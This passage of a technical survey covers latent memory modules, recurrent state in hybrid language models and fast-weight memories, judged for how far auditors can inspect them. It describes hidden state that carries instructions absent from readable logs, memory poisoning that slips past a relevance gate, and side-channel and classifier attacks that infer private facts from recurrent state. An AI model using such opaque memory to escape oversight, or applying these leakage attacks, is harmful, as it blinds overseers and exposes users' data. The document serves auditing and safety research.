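If the reader model takes the vectors directly, the decoded text shows what the encoder stored but not how the model interpreted it. The gap between the middle columns of the table is evidence that the two differ, because a model that treated the vectors as equivalent to the text would answer about equally well from both. The decoder also tolerates a lot of noise. Zhang and colleagues got stable reconstructions after adding random noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.8 to the vectors. That is good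 for storage, but it means that many different vectors decode to the same words, so the text doesn't show how those vectors differ. A system with a decodable memory therefore passes the recovery test fairly well but can still fail the other two.

An auditor could check a reconstruction by re-encoding the decoded text and comparing the vectors, as with embeddings. This check would need testing, since nobody has yet established how much the vectors differ when the decoded text contains a wrong name.

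### Content and trust in FocusMem

*FocusMem* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026; a different team despite the similar names) describes a memory module for agents that operate websites by looking at screenshots. The module draws on complete records of successful earlier tasks (episodic memory) and on earlier steps of the current task that have dropped out of view (working memory). It compresses each item into 8 vectors for a frozen Qwen3-VL-8B, with at most 48 vectors in total.

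Most earlier latent memory modules are trained only to make the next action more probable. FocusMem adds two training signals for the memory's content. First, the frozen model describes an item from the raw screenshots, and the compressor learns to make the model produce the same description, with nearly the same probabilities, from the vectors alone. Second, the compressor learns to support answers to questions suited to the type of memory, such as what can be learned from an earlier task or what remains to be done in the current one. Another component recomputes the vectors at every step to suit the current screen.

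The content probes are among the few experiments that apply the description test directly to a memory module. The reader model received only the 8 vectors for an item and answered questions about it. A judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared each answer with the original screenshots and scored it from 0 to 100. Each row covers 200 items.

| Memory and training | General content | Role-specific content | Kinds of question not used in training |
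|---|---|---|---|
| Episodic, next action only | 54.2 | 50.8 | 47.1 |
| Episodic, with content training | 74.6 | 74.1 | 70.3 |
| Working, next action only | 57.6 | 54.9 | 50.5 |
| Working, with content training | 76.9 | 77.2 | 73.5 |

A module can be trained to hold content that its reader model can put into words, and this ability carries over to new kinds of question. The scores lack a baseline for an empty or unrelated memory, so part of each may reflect good guesses about what people do on websites. A more serious limit for auditing is that Zhang and colleagues switched off the step-by-step recomputation for these probes, so they tested a fixed summary of each item, while the working agent acts on vectors that change with every screen.

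FocusMem handles trust separately from content. A small gate compares each block of 8 vectors with the agent's current situation and removes blocks that score below a threshold. In training, the gate learns to reject records from unrelated tasks, and the software prevents the training signal from altering the vectors' contents.

To test the gate, Zhang and colleagues replaced up to all three retrieved records with clearly irrelevant ones at every step of two sets of 100 web tasks. Without the gate, the agent's success rate fell sharply. When all three records were replaced, the success rate was 9 to 11 points higher with the gate than without it. The share of episodic blocks that the gate let through fell from 86 percent to 35 percent at that level, so some still reached the agent.

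The gate's "trust" score measures relevance rather than trustworthiness. Someone who poisons an agent's memory would presumably write a record that closely fits the task but contains one bad step, and the gate was not trained to detect such records. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test subtler mismatches or out-of-date working memory. To judge a suspicious block, a reviewer would need the original screenshots. If the system had discarded them, the reviewer would have only the gate's score.

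The same team also tested whether the agent uses the content of its memory, a useful check given the mixed results for caches that agents send each other. Across 100 decisions, replacing the records with those of other tasks from the same domain kept only a little of the benefit, and removing the records eliminated most of it.

### How good the text comparisons are

A fair comparison would give a text memory the same source material, training and reader model as the latent memory. The papers vary widely in how close they come to this.

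| Module | Largest reader model | Text alternative | Latent result | Text result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElasticMem | Llama-3.1-8B | Text memory with the same reward training and a larger adapter | 84.1% on LoCoMo | 68.2% |
| NextMem | Qwen3-8B | The same passages as plain text | 28.7% on LoCoMo, or 54.1% if decoded | 69.9% |
| FocusMem | Qwen3-VL-8B | ReasoningBank, which stores written lessons | 48.3% of web tasks | 31.7% |
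| FlashMem | Qwen3-32B | None | | |

ElasticMem's headline figures exaggerate its lead. With Qwen2.5-7B, ElasticMem answered 83 percent of memory questions correctly on average, against 43 percent for the best of seven text systems. However, Feng and colleagues describe retraining only the latent baselines on each benchmark. On the simulated household tasks of ALFWorld, the latent methods also worked from skill cards written by Gemini, while the text systems got raw records. Feng and colleagues ran a second comparison in which a text memory had the same information and the same kind of training as ElasticMem. On LoCoMo, this text memory scored 68 percent, up from 42 percent for the best off-the-shelf text system, which closes about three fifths of the gap. ElasticMem's remaining lead of 16 points is the best evidence here that latent memory can beat text, but the team that designed ElasticMem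 ran the comparison and cautions that it does not isolate the effect of variable budgets.

FocusMem's text baseline was weak for a similar reason. FocusMem's compressor was trained on 23,438 successful web sessions, while the model that received the text lessons had no such training. A latent module trained on the same sessions to predict next actions reached 33.7 percent, barely above the text baseline, so the training data alone does not explain FocusMem's result. Still, Qwen3-VL-32B, a larger model from the same family, reached 46.2 percent with no memory at all.

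*Implicit Graph, Explicit Retrieval* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared MemGen with the strongest simple alternative, letting the model read the full text, on questions about long documents. With Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 54.6 percent for MemGen and 54.7 percent for the full text, and with two smaller models the full text did better. MemGen's answers overlapped more with the reference wording, so the result depends somewhat on the measure. Several text memory systems did far worse than both. Ordinary retrieval scored only 16 percent, possibly because it was poorly configured. The paper's own system, LatentGraphMem, averaged 63.3 percent. It searches over vectors but gives the reader model a short list of facts in words, so the part that matters most to an auditor is still readable.

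ElasticMem uses fewer tokens than the text systems, but the savings are smaller than they look. It averaged 443 tokens per memory question, against 1,157 to 16,985 for the text systems. On ALFWorld it used 9,033 tokens per task, and the lowest count for a text system was 9,933. These counts come from the weaker comparison, so they do not show how many tokens the well-trained text memory would need.

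Using fewer tokens also doesn't always save time. FocusMem raised the time per task on a shopping benchmark from 73 seconds without memory to 110 seconds, because the computation it added to each step took longer than the steps it saved. FlashMem was 23 percent slower than the plain model at its longest context. ElasticMem was the fastest of the latent methods that Feng and colleagues timed, but that doesn't show whether it is faster than a good text memory. Estimating how much a rule requiring readable memory would slow agents down, if at all, would require comparing the two.

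All of these results come from open models with at most 32 billion weights, and most from models with 8 billion or fewer. Hou and colleagues list models with hundreds of billions of weights as untested. The NextMem and FocusMem teams have published code, but none of the five papers describes a deployed product that uses its module, and no such product seems to be publicly known. One practical obstacle is that a module of this kind has to be trained for one reader model and insert vectors into its input, while companies that sell access to their models generally accept only text, images and similar inputs. A provider could avoid this problem by building a module into its own service. OpenAI's encrypted compaction item is the one case where outsiders have reason to wonder whether a provider has done so.

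## Fixed-size recurrent state in hybrid models

Many released models have recurrent state built in, whereas a latent memory module has to be trained and attached. These hybrid models use attention in some layers and replace it with recurrent layers in the rest. Each recurrent layer maintains a block of numbers and updates it at every token. *LinearKV* (Liu, Qi et al., 2026) reports that OLMo-Hybrid-7B has 8 attention layers and 24 recurrent layers, Qwen3.6-27B has 16 and 48, and Granite-4.0-H-Tiny has 4 and 36.

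Recurrent state is attractive because it doesn't grow as the model reads. In Qwen3.5-4B, whose dimensions Villani (2026) lists in *LatentPort*, the 24 recurrent layers hold about 12.6 million numbers, or 48 MiB, whether the model has read ten tokens or a million. The cache of the eight attention layers grows by 32 KiB per token, reaching 128 MiB after 4,096 tokens.

### How the state changes at each token

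Liu and colleagues write the update at token $i$ in a form that covers both of the common designs:

$$S_i=T_iS_{i-1}+u_i$$

Here $S_i$ is the state, a matrix; $u_i$ is what the new token adds; and $T_i$ is what the layer does to the old contents first. In the Mamba-2 design, $T_i$ multiplies everything by one number between 0 and 1, so old contents fade evenly. In Gated DeltaNet, the design in the Qwen models,

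$$T_i=\alpha_i(I-\beta_ik_ik_i^\top),\qquad u_i=\beta_ik_iv_i^\top$$

where $k_i$ and $v_i$ are a key and a value, much as in attention. The bracket removes some of what the state held under the key $k_i$ before the new value goes in, and $\alpha_i$ fades the rest. The weights that compute all these quantities stay fixed, unlike those of memory modules that learn by gradient descent during use.

A state of two numbers is enough to show the effect. With $\alpha=\beta=1$ and single-number values, a first token writes 5 under the key (1, 0) and a second writes 3 under (0, 1), so the state is (5, 3). A third token writes 10 under the key (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps both earlier keys, and the state becomes (7.76, 6.68). A query with the third key then returns exactly 10, but a query with the first key returns 7.76 instead of the 5 that the first token wrote.

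Both numbers now mix contributions from all three tokens, and many other sequences of writes would have produced the same pair. The same is true of the full-size matrix, since applying the update repeatedly from an empty state gives

$$S_N=u_N+T_Nu_{N-1}+T_NT_{N-1}u_{N-2}+\dots$$

and the model keeps only the total. The state therefore has no entry for each token, so the token-by-token matching that works on a KV cache can't get started. An attacker with only the final state would have no way to confirm the first word before guessing all the others. An auditor who already has a suspected transcript could still run the model on it and compare the final states.

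Some serving software periodically saves copies of the recurrent state because it can't recover an earlier state after overwriting it. *FrontierReplay* (2026) describes a default setting that saves a copy every 528 tokens for Qwen3.5-9B and every 1,568 tokens for Falcon-H1-7B. With such copies, an auditor could narrow a change in the state to the tokens between two consecutive copies.

### What attention recalls and what the state controls

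Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, separated the two kinds of memory with a method they call split-prefill:

1. The model reads a context, such as a small dictionary or the instruction "Answer only in French", and the software saves the KV cache and the recurrent state.
2. The software gives a fresh copy of the model both of them, only the cache, or only the state.
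3. The model reads a question, identical in all three conditions, and answers it.

The four tasks were looking up a value in a dictionary of 15 to 30 entries, naming the item at a given position in a list, answering an English question in the language specified in the context, and staying in a persona such as a pirate. A separate language model graded the personas. Each cell below gives the percentage scores with both memories, with only the cache, and with only the recurrent state.

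| Model | Dictionary | List position | Answer language | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100 / 89 / 0 | 100 / 98 / 0 | 97 / 1 / 70 | 69 / 14 / 49 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100 / 99 / 0 | 100 / 100 / 0 | 99 / 8 / 83 | 74 / 31 / 66 |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 100 / 64 / 0 | 96 / 83 / 0 | 94 / 1 / 79 | 71 / 6 / 28 |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 100 / 99 / 0 | 100 / 98 / 0 | 92 / 5 / 61 | 75 / 29 / 25 |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 100 / 85 / 0 | 100 / 96 / 2 | 96 / 25 / 41 | 80 / 33 / 18 |

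In the paper's two main models, Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B, the cache alone preserved 64 to 98 percent of full accuracy on exact retrieval, and the state alone preserved none. The pattern reversed for language and persona. A software fault could have produced the zeros, because many implementations silently ignore a restored state when the question arrives as a block of several tokens. Afendulev and colleagues found this happening in one model, and they required proof for every model that the restored state changed its output.

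The division is less clear in the larger Falcon models, where the cache carried the persona at least as well as the state did. Falcon-H1 runs attention and recurrence side by side within each layer, whereas Qwen3.5 alternates them, but the experiments don't show whether this difference is the cause. Three hybrids from other developers followed the Qwen pattern.

Removing one memory creates a condition that never occurs in normal use, and that mismatch may cause some of the losses. Afendulev and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, state-swap, in which both memories are intact but come from different contexts. For example, context A contains a dictionary and an instruction to answer in French, while context B has different values under the same keys and an instruction to answer in German. The model gets A's cache and B's state, then one question. In Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B, at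 least 99 percent of answers gave A's value in B's language. The figure was 87 to 89 percent for Falcon-H1-7B and about 71 percent for Falcon-H1-34B.

"Retrieval" here means getting a stored item back, and the recurrent layers may still help with that. They process the question in every condition, and *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that they build the query attention uses for its search. *The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) also finds some retrieval from the state itself. Writing a different fact into the recurrent layers after a model's last attention layer multiplied the odds of an answer based on that fact by 1.3 to 2.7 in four of seven hybrids. A test that counts only exact answers could easily miss an effect of that size.

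### Consequences for oversight

In ordinary use, the cache and the state come from the same text, so a log of that text contains every instruction. But an instruction's presence in the log, or even in the cache, does not show that the model is following it. Afendulev and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B only the cache and asked which language it should answer in. It named the right language in English 90 percent of the time, but gave the name in that language only 5 percent of the time.

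The log becomes misleading when the state outlasts the text, for instance if a service trims old messages but carries the state forward. In the swap experiment, an extreme version of this, the text behind the cache contained a request for French, but the model answered in German because of a context that had left no readable trace. The evidence covers only language and persona, which are visible in the output. Nobody in these studies tested whether a refusal policy or a concealed aim would survive in the state in the same way.

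Asking a model about its recurrent state is a poor substitute for reading a transcript. Afendulev and colleagues gave models lists of related words (bed, rest, pillow, dream) and asked whether an absent but related word, such as "sleep", had been on the list. With only the recurrent state, Qwen3.5-4B said yes to 87 percent of these absent words, compared with 98 percent of words that were on the list and 10 percent of unrelated words. The state therefore kept good evidence of the list's subject but poor evidence of its exact contents. A related test, in which "sunflower" and "moonlight" might produce a false memory of "sunlight", found a weaker effect. Qwen3.5-4B accepted 32 percent of such words, but it also accepted 18 percent when only the first half of the word had appeared in the list. The 27B model showed no difference between these two conditions.

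An observer can also read the recurrent state without asking the model. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, translated states into vocabulary words by estimating how a change in the state affects the model's later output. In one test, Mamba-2, a model with no attention, read a question about which U.S. state the Space Needle is in. The method ranked "Seattle" first from the end of the landmark's name to the end of the prompt, though the prompt never mentions the city. After a model read an 80-word list, however, the method recovered only about seven of the words. Edits based on the method also often made a model output the edited word instead of using it to answer the question.

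### Inferring private facts from the state

Even if the original text can't be recovered from a state, someone may be able to infer particular facts from it. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026; a different team from the one behind Cache-to-Cache) tested this in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*. Their observer knows which model is running and has example histories of other people, along with the facts to be inferred about them. The test uses 8,192 of the 4.7 million numbers in Qwen3.5-2B's state, or 0.17 percent. Each is rounded to 8 bits, and the observer sees only how many of those bits are ones. A linear classifier fitted on 384 invented people then guesses facts about 128 others whose histories are worded differently.

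Each history contained a private condition, a secret "vault word", and rules for responding to three commands. Every item had four possible values.

| What the observer guesses | First run | Second run | Guessing at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private condition | 83.6% | 89.1% | 25% |
| Vault word | 43.0% | 33.6% | 25% |
| Rule for first command | 50.0% | 47.7% | 25% |
| Rule for second command | 43.0% | 43.8% | 25% |
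| Rule for third command | 35.2% | 40.6% | 25% |
| Condition and vault word together | 36.7% | 29.7% | 6.25% |

This multiple-choice test falls well short of recovery, because the classifier needs labelled examples of every possible answer and could not read out a password it had never seen. However, the observer had very little data. On a smaller model, Granite-4.0-H-350M, 32 well-chosen numbers were enough to identify the condition correctly 75 percent of the time.

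Fu and colleagues then continued the conversations with up to 24 turns about public matters and applied the original classifier unchanged. It still identified the condition for 42.2 percent of people. In otherwise identical conversations with the condition replaced and the rules removed, it picked the original condition only 21.1 percent of the time. The information also still affected the model's answers. When they replaced one history's recurrent state with that of a history with a different rule, and kept the cache, the odds of the second rule's answer relative to the first's rose in all 384 pairs, by about sixfold on average. This supports the split that Afendulev and colleagues found, though this experiment used response rules instead of language and persona.

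The observer could also infer personal details that nobody had stated. A classifier used states computed from the comments of 300 synthetic authors to estimate age with an average error of 6.6 years, compared with 11.3 for always guessing the median. Predictions of sex, relationship status and education also beat their baselines. It is unclear whether the model itself had inferred age, because the classifier may have picked up on topics and phrasing that correlate with it.

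The added risk from these results depends on what an attacker can access. An attacker who can copy the state can usually also copy the KV cache, from which the text itself can be recovered. The state matters more where a service has protected or deleted the cache and the text but kept the state. Because the state can retain information after the text is deleted, deletion is also hard to verify. *Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention* (2026) compared models that had never read a record with models whose attention had been blocked from it. In one example both gave the same answer, but blocking left a residue in the recurrent state. According to Fu and colleagues, someone can still exploit what remains by asking a question that already names the right candidate. A cleaner way to remove the record is to restore a state saved before it and replay the later text, which requires keeping that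 text.

Fu and colleagues also tried to learn about the state without access to its numbers. They ran one head's read of the state on a laboratory circuit board and recorded the board's power draw. A classifier identified the condition for 51 of 64 new people from these recordings, compared with 18 when the board processed a public state. This took physical access to the board and 409,600 recordings.

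An ordinary user account on a shared data-centre GPU could read the power draw of the whole card while another partition ran Granite-4.0-H-Tiny. That model activates different subnetworks depending on its state, which changes how long a request takes. When only the recurrent state differed between people, an attacker using the account estimated age with an error of 7.8 years, compared with 11.3 years for guessing the median. When the service kept ordinary complete caches, the error was 9.6 years, and some of that signal may have come from the attention cache. The attack needed repeated requests and more than five minutes per person, so it is stronger evidence that a leak exists than that attackers would use it.

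### Moving a state to another model

Villani tested whether a recurrent state is useful only to the model that produced it, using Qwen3.5-4B and the larger Qwen3.5-9B. The two models have different weights and internal vectors of different lengths (2,560 and 4,096 numbers), but their recurrent states have identical shapes.

The 4B model reads 4,096 tokens of a document, and Villani's software installs the resulting memory in the 9B model, either copied unchanged or "translated" with linear maps fitted on other documents. The 9B model never receives those tokens. It starts from the next word and predicts the following 64, with the true text supplied as it goes. The score is the average loss per token. Lower is better, and a drop of 0.69 means the model typically gave the right word twice the probability.

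| What the 9B model starts from | 64 books | 64 web documents |
|---|---|---|
| Its own reading of the document | 2.161 | 1.913 |
| Nothing | 3.246 | 2.842 |
| Translated cache only | 3.115 | not reported |
| Translated cache, copied recurrent state | 2.291 | 2.018 |
| Everything translated | 2.368 | 2.047 |
| Translated cache, copied state, small trained correction | not reported | 1.989 |
| Transferred memory of a different document | 3.316 | 3.178 |
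| (The 4B model continuing by itself) | 2.307 | 2.042 |

The cache alone was little better than no memory. Adding the recurrent state closed most of the gap and improved prediction for all 64 books. Part of the improvement may come from the test setup, since the cache-only model had an uninitialised state and the package also included a short buffer of recent inputs. In the wrong-document control, the 9B model predicted worse with another document's memory than with no memory, which shows that it uses what the memory contains. But this control replaced the cache and the state together, so it doesn't show how much of the document-specific content was in the state.

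Copying the recurrent state unchanged worked better than translating it. Even when Villani also copied the cache, using no fitted map, the 9B model kept about 82 percent of the benefit it would have had from reading the web documents itself. The two models therefore seem to store information in partly the same format. Villani suggests that shared training data or a shared training recipe may explain this, but tested neither explanation.

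After the transfer, the corrected 9B model beat the 4B model that had read the text. It missed all three of Villani's stricter thresholds for matching a 9B model that had read the text itself, and its most probable next word agreed with that native model's 86 percent of the time, against a target of 90 percent. The study covers one pair of sibling models in one direction and does not test free writing, where small errors could accumulate. More than one model can therefore sometimes use the same state, but there is no evidence yet that an unrelated model could.

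The receiving model's own log would begin in the middle of the document, so someone monitoring the model couldn't tell from the log what came before. Comparing the states numerically wouldn't necessarily help. On validation documents, the translated states were closer than the copied ones to the states the 9B model would have computed itself (an error of 0.50 against 0.67), but the copied states led to better predictions.

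## Memory modules whose weights change during use

Some systems store what they have read in the weights of a small network by training it a little further while they run. Researchers call these weights fast weights. The rest of the model's weights, called slow weights, stay as the developer trained them. Storing text this way makes the original harder to recover. It also raises the question of whether an auditor is examining a memory or a new version of the model.

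### Adding pairs to a matrix

The simplest fast-weight memory is a matrix $M$ that starts at zero. For each token, the layer computes a key and a value, as attention does, and adds their product to the matrix. A later query reads the memory by multiplication:

$$M_t=M_{t-1}+k_t^\top v_t,\qquad y_t=q_tM_t$$

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025) point out in *Titans* that one form of linear attention, a substitute for ordinary attention that needs less computation, reduces to these two lines.

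Suppose keys have two numbers and values have one. Writing 10 under the key (1, 0) adds (10, 0) to the store, and writing 5 under the key (0.6, 0.8) adds (3, 4). The store now holds (13, 4). Reading with (1, 0) returns 13 instead of 10, because the keys overlap and the second write adds 0.6 × 5 = 3 to the answer. Reading with (0.6, 0.8) returns 11 instead of 5.

Nobody can work out the writes from (13, 4) alone, because writing 13 under (1, 0) and 4 under (0, 1) gives the same store as a single write of about 13.6 under (0.96, 0.29). The store doesn't show the order of the writes either, since addition gives the same total in any order. As with recurrent state, someone who has the transcript can still check the transcript against the store.

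A larger matrix postpones the interference but doesn't remove it. With keys of 1,024 numbers, at most 1,024 keys can be perpendicular to each other, and any further key must overlap at least one of them. An operator who knows exactly what was written to an additive store can undo a write by subtracting it. In the example, subtracting the second write, 5 × (0.6, 0.8), from (13, 4) leaves (10, 0).

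### Writing by correcting a prediction

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, replaced the addition with a step of learning, which they call test-time training. Their layer holds a small model $f$ with weights $W$. For each token vector $x_t$ it computes

$$\ell(W;x_t)=\lVert f(\theta_Kx_t;W)-\theta_Vx_t\rVert^2$$

$$W_t=W_{t-1}-\eta\,\nabla\ell(W_{t-1};x_t),\qquad z_t=f(\theta_Qx_t;W_t)$$

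The matrices $\theta_K$, $\theta_V$ and $\theta_Q$ turn the token into a key, a value and a query. The loss $\ell$ measures how badly the memory predicts the value from the key. The update changes $W$ to reduce this error, by an amount that depends on the learning rate $\eta$. The layer then applies the updated memory to the query.

The model therefore learns in two ways. Before release, ordinary training adjusts the $\theta$ matrices and the rest of the network so that the updates to $W$ help the model predict the next token. After release, those weights stay fixed, but $W$ still changes with every sequence the model processes.

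The same two writes show how this differs from addition. Let $f$ be a single matrix, with a learning rate that corrects the whole error in one update. After the first write the store is (10, 0), which predicts 6 for the key (0.6, 0.8). The true value is 5, so the update subtracts the error, 1, times the key and leaves (9.4, −0.8). Reading with (0.6, 0.8) then returns 5, and reading with (1, 0) returns 9.4. Both are much closer to the true values, 5 and 10, than the additive store's 11 and 13.

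But each change now depends on what the store already held. Writing the same pairs in the opposite order gives (10, 4), and subtracting a record no longer deletes it, because the record also affected later updates.

When $f$ is a single matrix, this is the rule behind the Gated DeltaNet layers in the Qwen hybrids, apart from their extra fading. Whether to call such a layer's memory a recurrent state or fast weights is thus partly a choice of words. The distinction matters more when $f$ has several layers, since the memory can then store relationships that no single matrix can. Sun and colleagues tested both single-matrix and multi-layer memories in models of up to 1.3 billion weights. Both kept improving their predictions as they read more text, while Mamba, a recurrent model with a simpler state, stopped improving after about 16,000 tokens. They add that larger memory networks can still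 be slow to run, and that it is not yet clear whether the benefits outweigh this.

### Surprise, momentum and forgetting in Titans

Titans uses the same loss, which Behrouz and colleagues write as $\lVert\mathcal M_{t-1}(k_t)-v_t\rVert^2$, and changes the update:

$$S_t=\eta_tS_{t-1}-\theta_t\nabla\ell(\mathcal M_{t-1};x_t),\qquad \mathcal M_t=(1-\alpha_t)\mathcal M_{t-1}+S_t$$

Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient the "surprise" because it is large when the memory predicted the value badly. The gradient may become very small a few steps after an important event, so a memory that learned only from the current surprise could miss what follows. The update therefore carries over a share $\eta_t$ of the previous change, as in gradient descent with momentum. $\alpha_t$ sets how much the memory forgets, from 0 (keep everything) to 1 (clear it). The model computes $\eta_t$, $\theta_t$ and $\alpha_t$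 from the token, so it has learned when to write strongly and when to forget.

Momentum makes a change harder to trace to its cause. In the same example, if half of each change is carried over and a tenth of the store is forgotten at each step, the store after the second token is (13.4, −0.8) instead of (9.4, −0.8). The second token alone would have lowered the first number by 0.6, but the number rose by 3.4 because the carried-over half of the first write added 5 and forgetting removed 1. Comparing the store before and after the second token would therefore suggest that this token caused the rise, when the first token did.

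In one version of Titans, the model queries the memory with a segment of text and places the results beside that segment. It then applies attention to both and stores the output in the memory, so what it stores depends on what it retrieved earlier.

Behrouz and colleagues report that Titans beat all the recurrent and hybrid models they compared it with, as well as transformers with the same context window, and was competitive with transformers that could attend to the entire context. They scaled it to more than two million tokens on a test of finding a planted fact. Their models had between 170 and 760 million weights, which was small even at the time.

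*Titans* was published without code. Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, rebuilt the system and found that the paper left several choices open, such as whether predictions come from the last chunk of text or from all of them, and whether the memory block can be stacked. They confirmed that the memory module helps. In a film-recommendation test, one ranking score was 0.34 with attention alone and 0.44 with memory, but BERT4Rec, an existing recommender, scored 0.45. Titans correctly guessed 5.5 percent of hidden words in news articles, compared with 5.6 percent for a conventional model and 5.2 percent for Titans without memory. On time series, the memory module alone beat two baselines, but its results fell short of the original paper's figures.

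Their inputs were at most 512 tokens long, so these tests don't address the two-million-token claim. Di Nepi and colleagues also froze the rest of the model and let only the memory keep learning from news text. After 50 passes, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and with more passes it slowly fell. This test is closer to continual learning from a collection of articles than to remembering one document. The result is therefore compatible with the module helping within a sequence, but it is evidence against a model being able to keep improving by updating its memory alone.

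Later that year, Google researchers including all three creators of Titans wrote in *TNT* (Li, Behrouz and colleagues, 2025) that memories of this kind generally don't yet match the best transformers, and that training them often uses less than 5 to 10 percent of the hardware's peak speed. They also identified a mismatch relevant to predicting what a memory will return. The updates teach the memory to map keys to values, but the model reads it with queries, which may lie outside the region where the memory has learned anything.

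### Adding fast weights to existing models

More recent work adds fast weights to models that already exist. Pan and Behrouz (2026), in *Titan-Llama*, changed the first four layers of Llama-3.2-1B so that they attend only to the current segment of text, and gave those layers Titans-style memories for everything earlier. Their method starts from an exact identity. If attention gives a share $\lambda$ of its weight to older tokens, its output is

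$$O=\lambda\,O_{\text{hist}}+(1-\lambda)\,O_{\text{local}}$$

where $O_{\text{hist}}$ and $O_{\text{local}}$ are what attention would return from the older tokens alone and from the current segment alone. The software replaces $O_{\text{hist}}$ with the memory's output and has a small network estimate $\lambda$. Pan and Behrouz trained only the added parts, about 1 percent of the total weights.

The memory raised accuracy from 23.9 to 40.5 percent on QuALITY, a set of questions about long texts. The lower score comes from a very weak baseline, the model with its early layers cut off from older text and nothing added to compensate. The retrieval tests below, from the RULER benchmark, also compare the memory with the original model. Each cell gives the percentage correct at 4,000, then 32,000 tokens.

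| Task | Original model | Older text cut off | Cut off, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a single planted value | 100 / 99 | 11 / 0 | 97 / 79 |
| Find the right value among many similar records | 82 / 57 | 0 / 0 | 91 / 39 |
| Return the values for several keys | 100 / 84 | 0 / 0 | 97 / 35 |

The memory recovers most of what the cut removed, but at 32,000 tokens, twice the longest text in its training, it is much weaker at every task except finding a single value. Pan and Behrouz first tried to train the memory to reproduce $O_{\text{hist}}$, but found this ineffective. They then trained it only to help predict the next token, so its output need not resemble what the model would have read from the older text. This design is easier to audit because the remaining layers keep full attention and therefore an ordinary KV cache.

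*MoNe* (Cho, Chae and colleagues, 2026) removes the cache for the context. Its module attaches to every layer of a frozen model, reads a document in segments of 512 tokens, and updates its fast weights after each one. To answer a question, the model receives only the question and what the memory returns for it. With Qwen2.5-0.5B and 128,000 tokens of context, MoNe found a planted fact 96 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for ordinary retrieval and 28 percent for the model reading the full text. MoNe used about a fifth of the memory and computation that reading the full text required.

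The comparison somewhat favors MoNe. The model it was compared with is very small, has a native context window of only 32,000 tokens, and received no extra training, whereas Cho and colleagues trained MoNe's added parts to support correct answers. The result still shows that fast weights alone can hold specific facts across a long text. A service can also save the final state, use it to answer many questions, and extend it when new text arrives.

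In-Place TTT adds no module at all. It updates one of the matrices that the transformer already has in each layer, the last one in the layer's feed-forward network. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Select-TTT*, give the update for chunk $i$ of the text as

$$W^{(i+1)}=W^{(i)}+\eta\,\hat V_i^\top Z_i$$

where $Z_i$ holds the matrix's inputs (the keys) and $\hat V_i$ holds targets computed from the tokens that come next. This is the additive store again, on top of a trained matrix, and it has the same trouble with interference. On LongMemEval-S, a test of memory for long chat histories, In-Place TTT raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 33.4 to only 33.6 percent. When Wu and colleagues used the benchmark's labels to write the chunks containing the answer more strongly, accuracy rose to 37.8 percent. When they wrote the irrelevant chunks more strongly, it fell as low as 29.6.

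They then replaced the labels with an automatic estimate, from the model's output layer, of how closely each chunk relates to the user's question. The software scales each chunk's update according to this estimate. This improved accuracy on two benchmarks with two models. The same chat history therefore produces different weights depending on the question, so a log of the history alone would not be enough to reproduce them.

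### Turning an agent's experience into training data

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory*, built a system called TMEM for agents whose history outgrows their context window. Instead of leaving a summary in the prompt, the agent trains on what it has learned:

1. When the working context passes a limit (4,096 to 12,288 tokens, depending on the task), the software asks the model to write question-and-answer pairs that the session supports.
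2. The software trains a small adapter on those pairs for five passes. The adapter covers the feed-forward networks of the last four layers.
3. It clears the working context and carries no text forward.
4. The agent continues with the updated adapter. Later updates in the same episode build on earlier ones, while the base model stays fixed.

On LongMemEval-S with Qwen3-8B, TMEM scored 41.9 for word overlap with the correct answers, compared with 31.7 for written summaries and 29.0 for a retrieval system. On a search task, TMEM led retrieval by only one point (26.4 to 25.4), a result Ren and colleagues call directional rather than decisive. TMEM took more time and memory than the summaries.

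The form of the training text strongly affected the results. With Qwen3-4B, the LongMemEval-S score was 41.2 with question-and-answer pairs, 35.4 with free-form summaries, and 10.4 when the adapter trained on the raw session. The weak result for raw text helps oversight, because the best version of this memory is written as readable sentences before it is trained into weights. But Ren and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to make the model write pairs that lead to better final answers, which added about five points. That reward depends on the outcome of the task and does not require the pairs to remain an accurate record of the session.

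The same text can affect an agent differently as a summary in the prompt than as an update to the weights. *No Time Like the Present* (2026) compares the two by giving an agent one text either as a note or as training data for an adapter. In episodes longer than 30 steps, newer observations displaced the note and the agent got stuck as before, while the adapter's effect lasted. This persistence is the reason to use the method, but it also means that a mistaken lesson would keep affecting the agent after its text has left the prompt.

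*NavTTT* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses fast weights in an agent that navigates buildings from camera images, including on a humanoid robot. The agent keeps only the most useful parts of each image, and its memory lasts for one journey. It reached its destination in 66.7 percent of simulated journeys on one benchmark, about six percentage points more than a recent competitor.

### Where memory ends and weights begin

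When a system learns while it runs, the criterion "outside the trained weights" is no longer enough to decide what counts as memory. Sun and colleagues describe their fast weights, $W$, as "merely a hidden state, not a parameter". In-Place TTT is harder to classify because it changes the model's own trained weights. Its developer can still keep the trained matrix and the accumulated change in separate files, and on that view the change is the memory store. Because the location of the weights decides little, the table compares three arrangements on four other criteria.

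| | Per-session module | Per-user adapter | Continual fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One document or session, longer if someone saves it | Months or years | Until the next update |
| Scope | One session | One person | All users |
| Who triggers a write | The update rule, at every token or chunk | Software on a schedule, or the agent when its context fills up | The developer |
| Reset | Reload the starting weights and lose one session | Delete the adapter and lose one person's history | Return to an old checkpoint and lose what the model learned for everyone |

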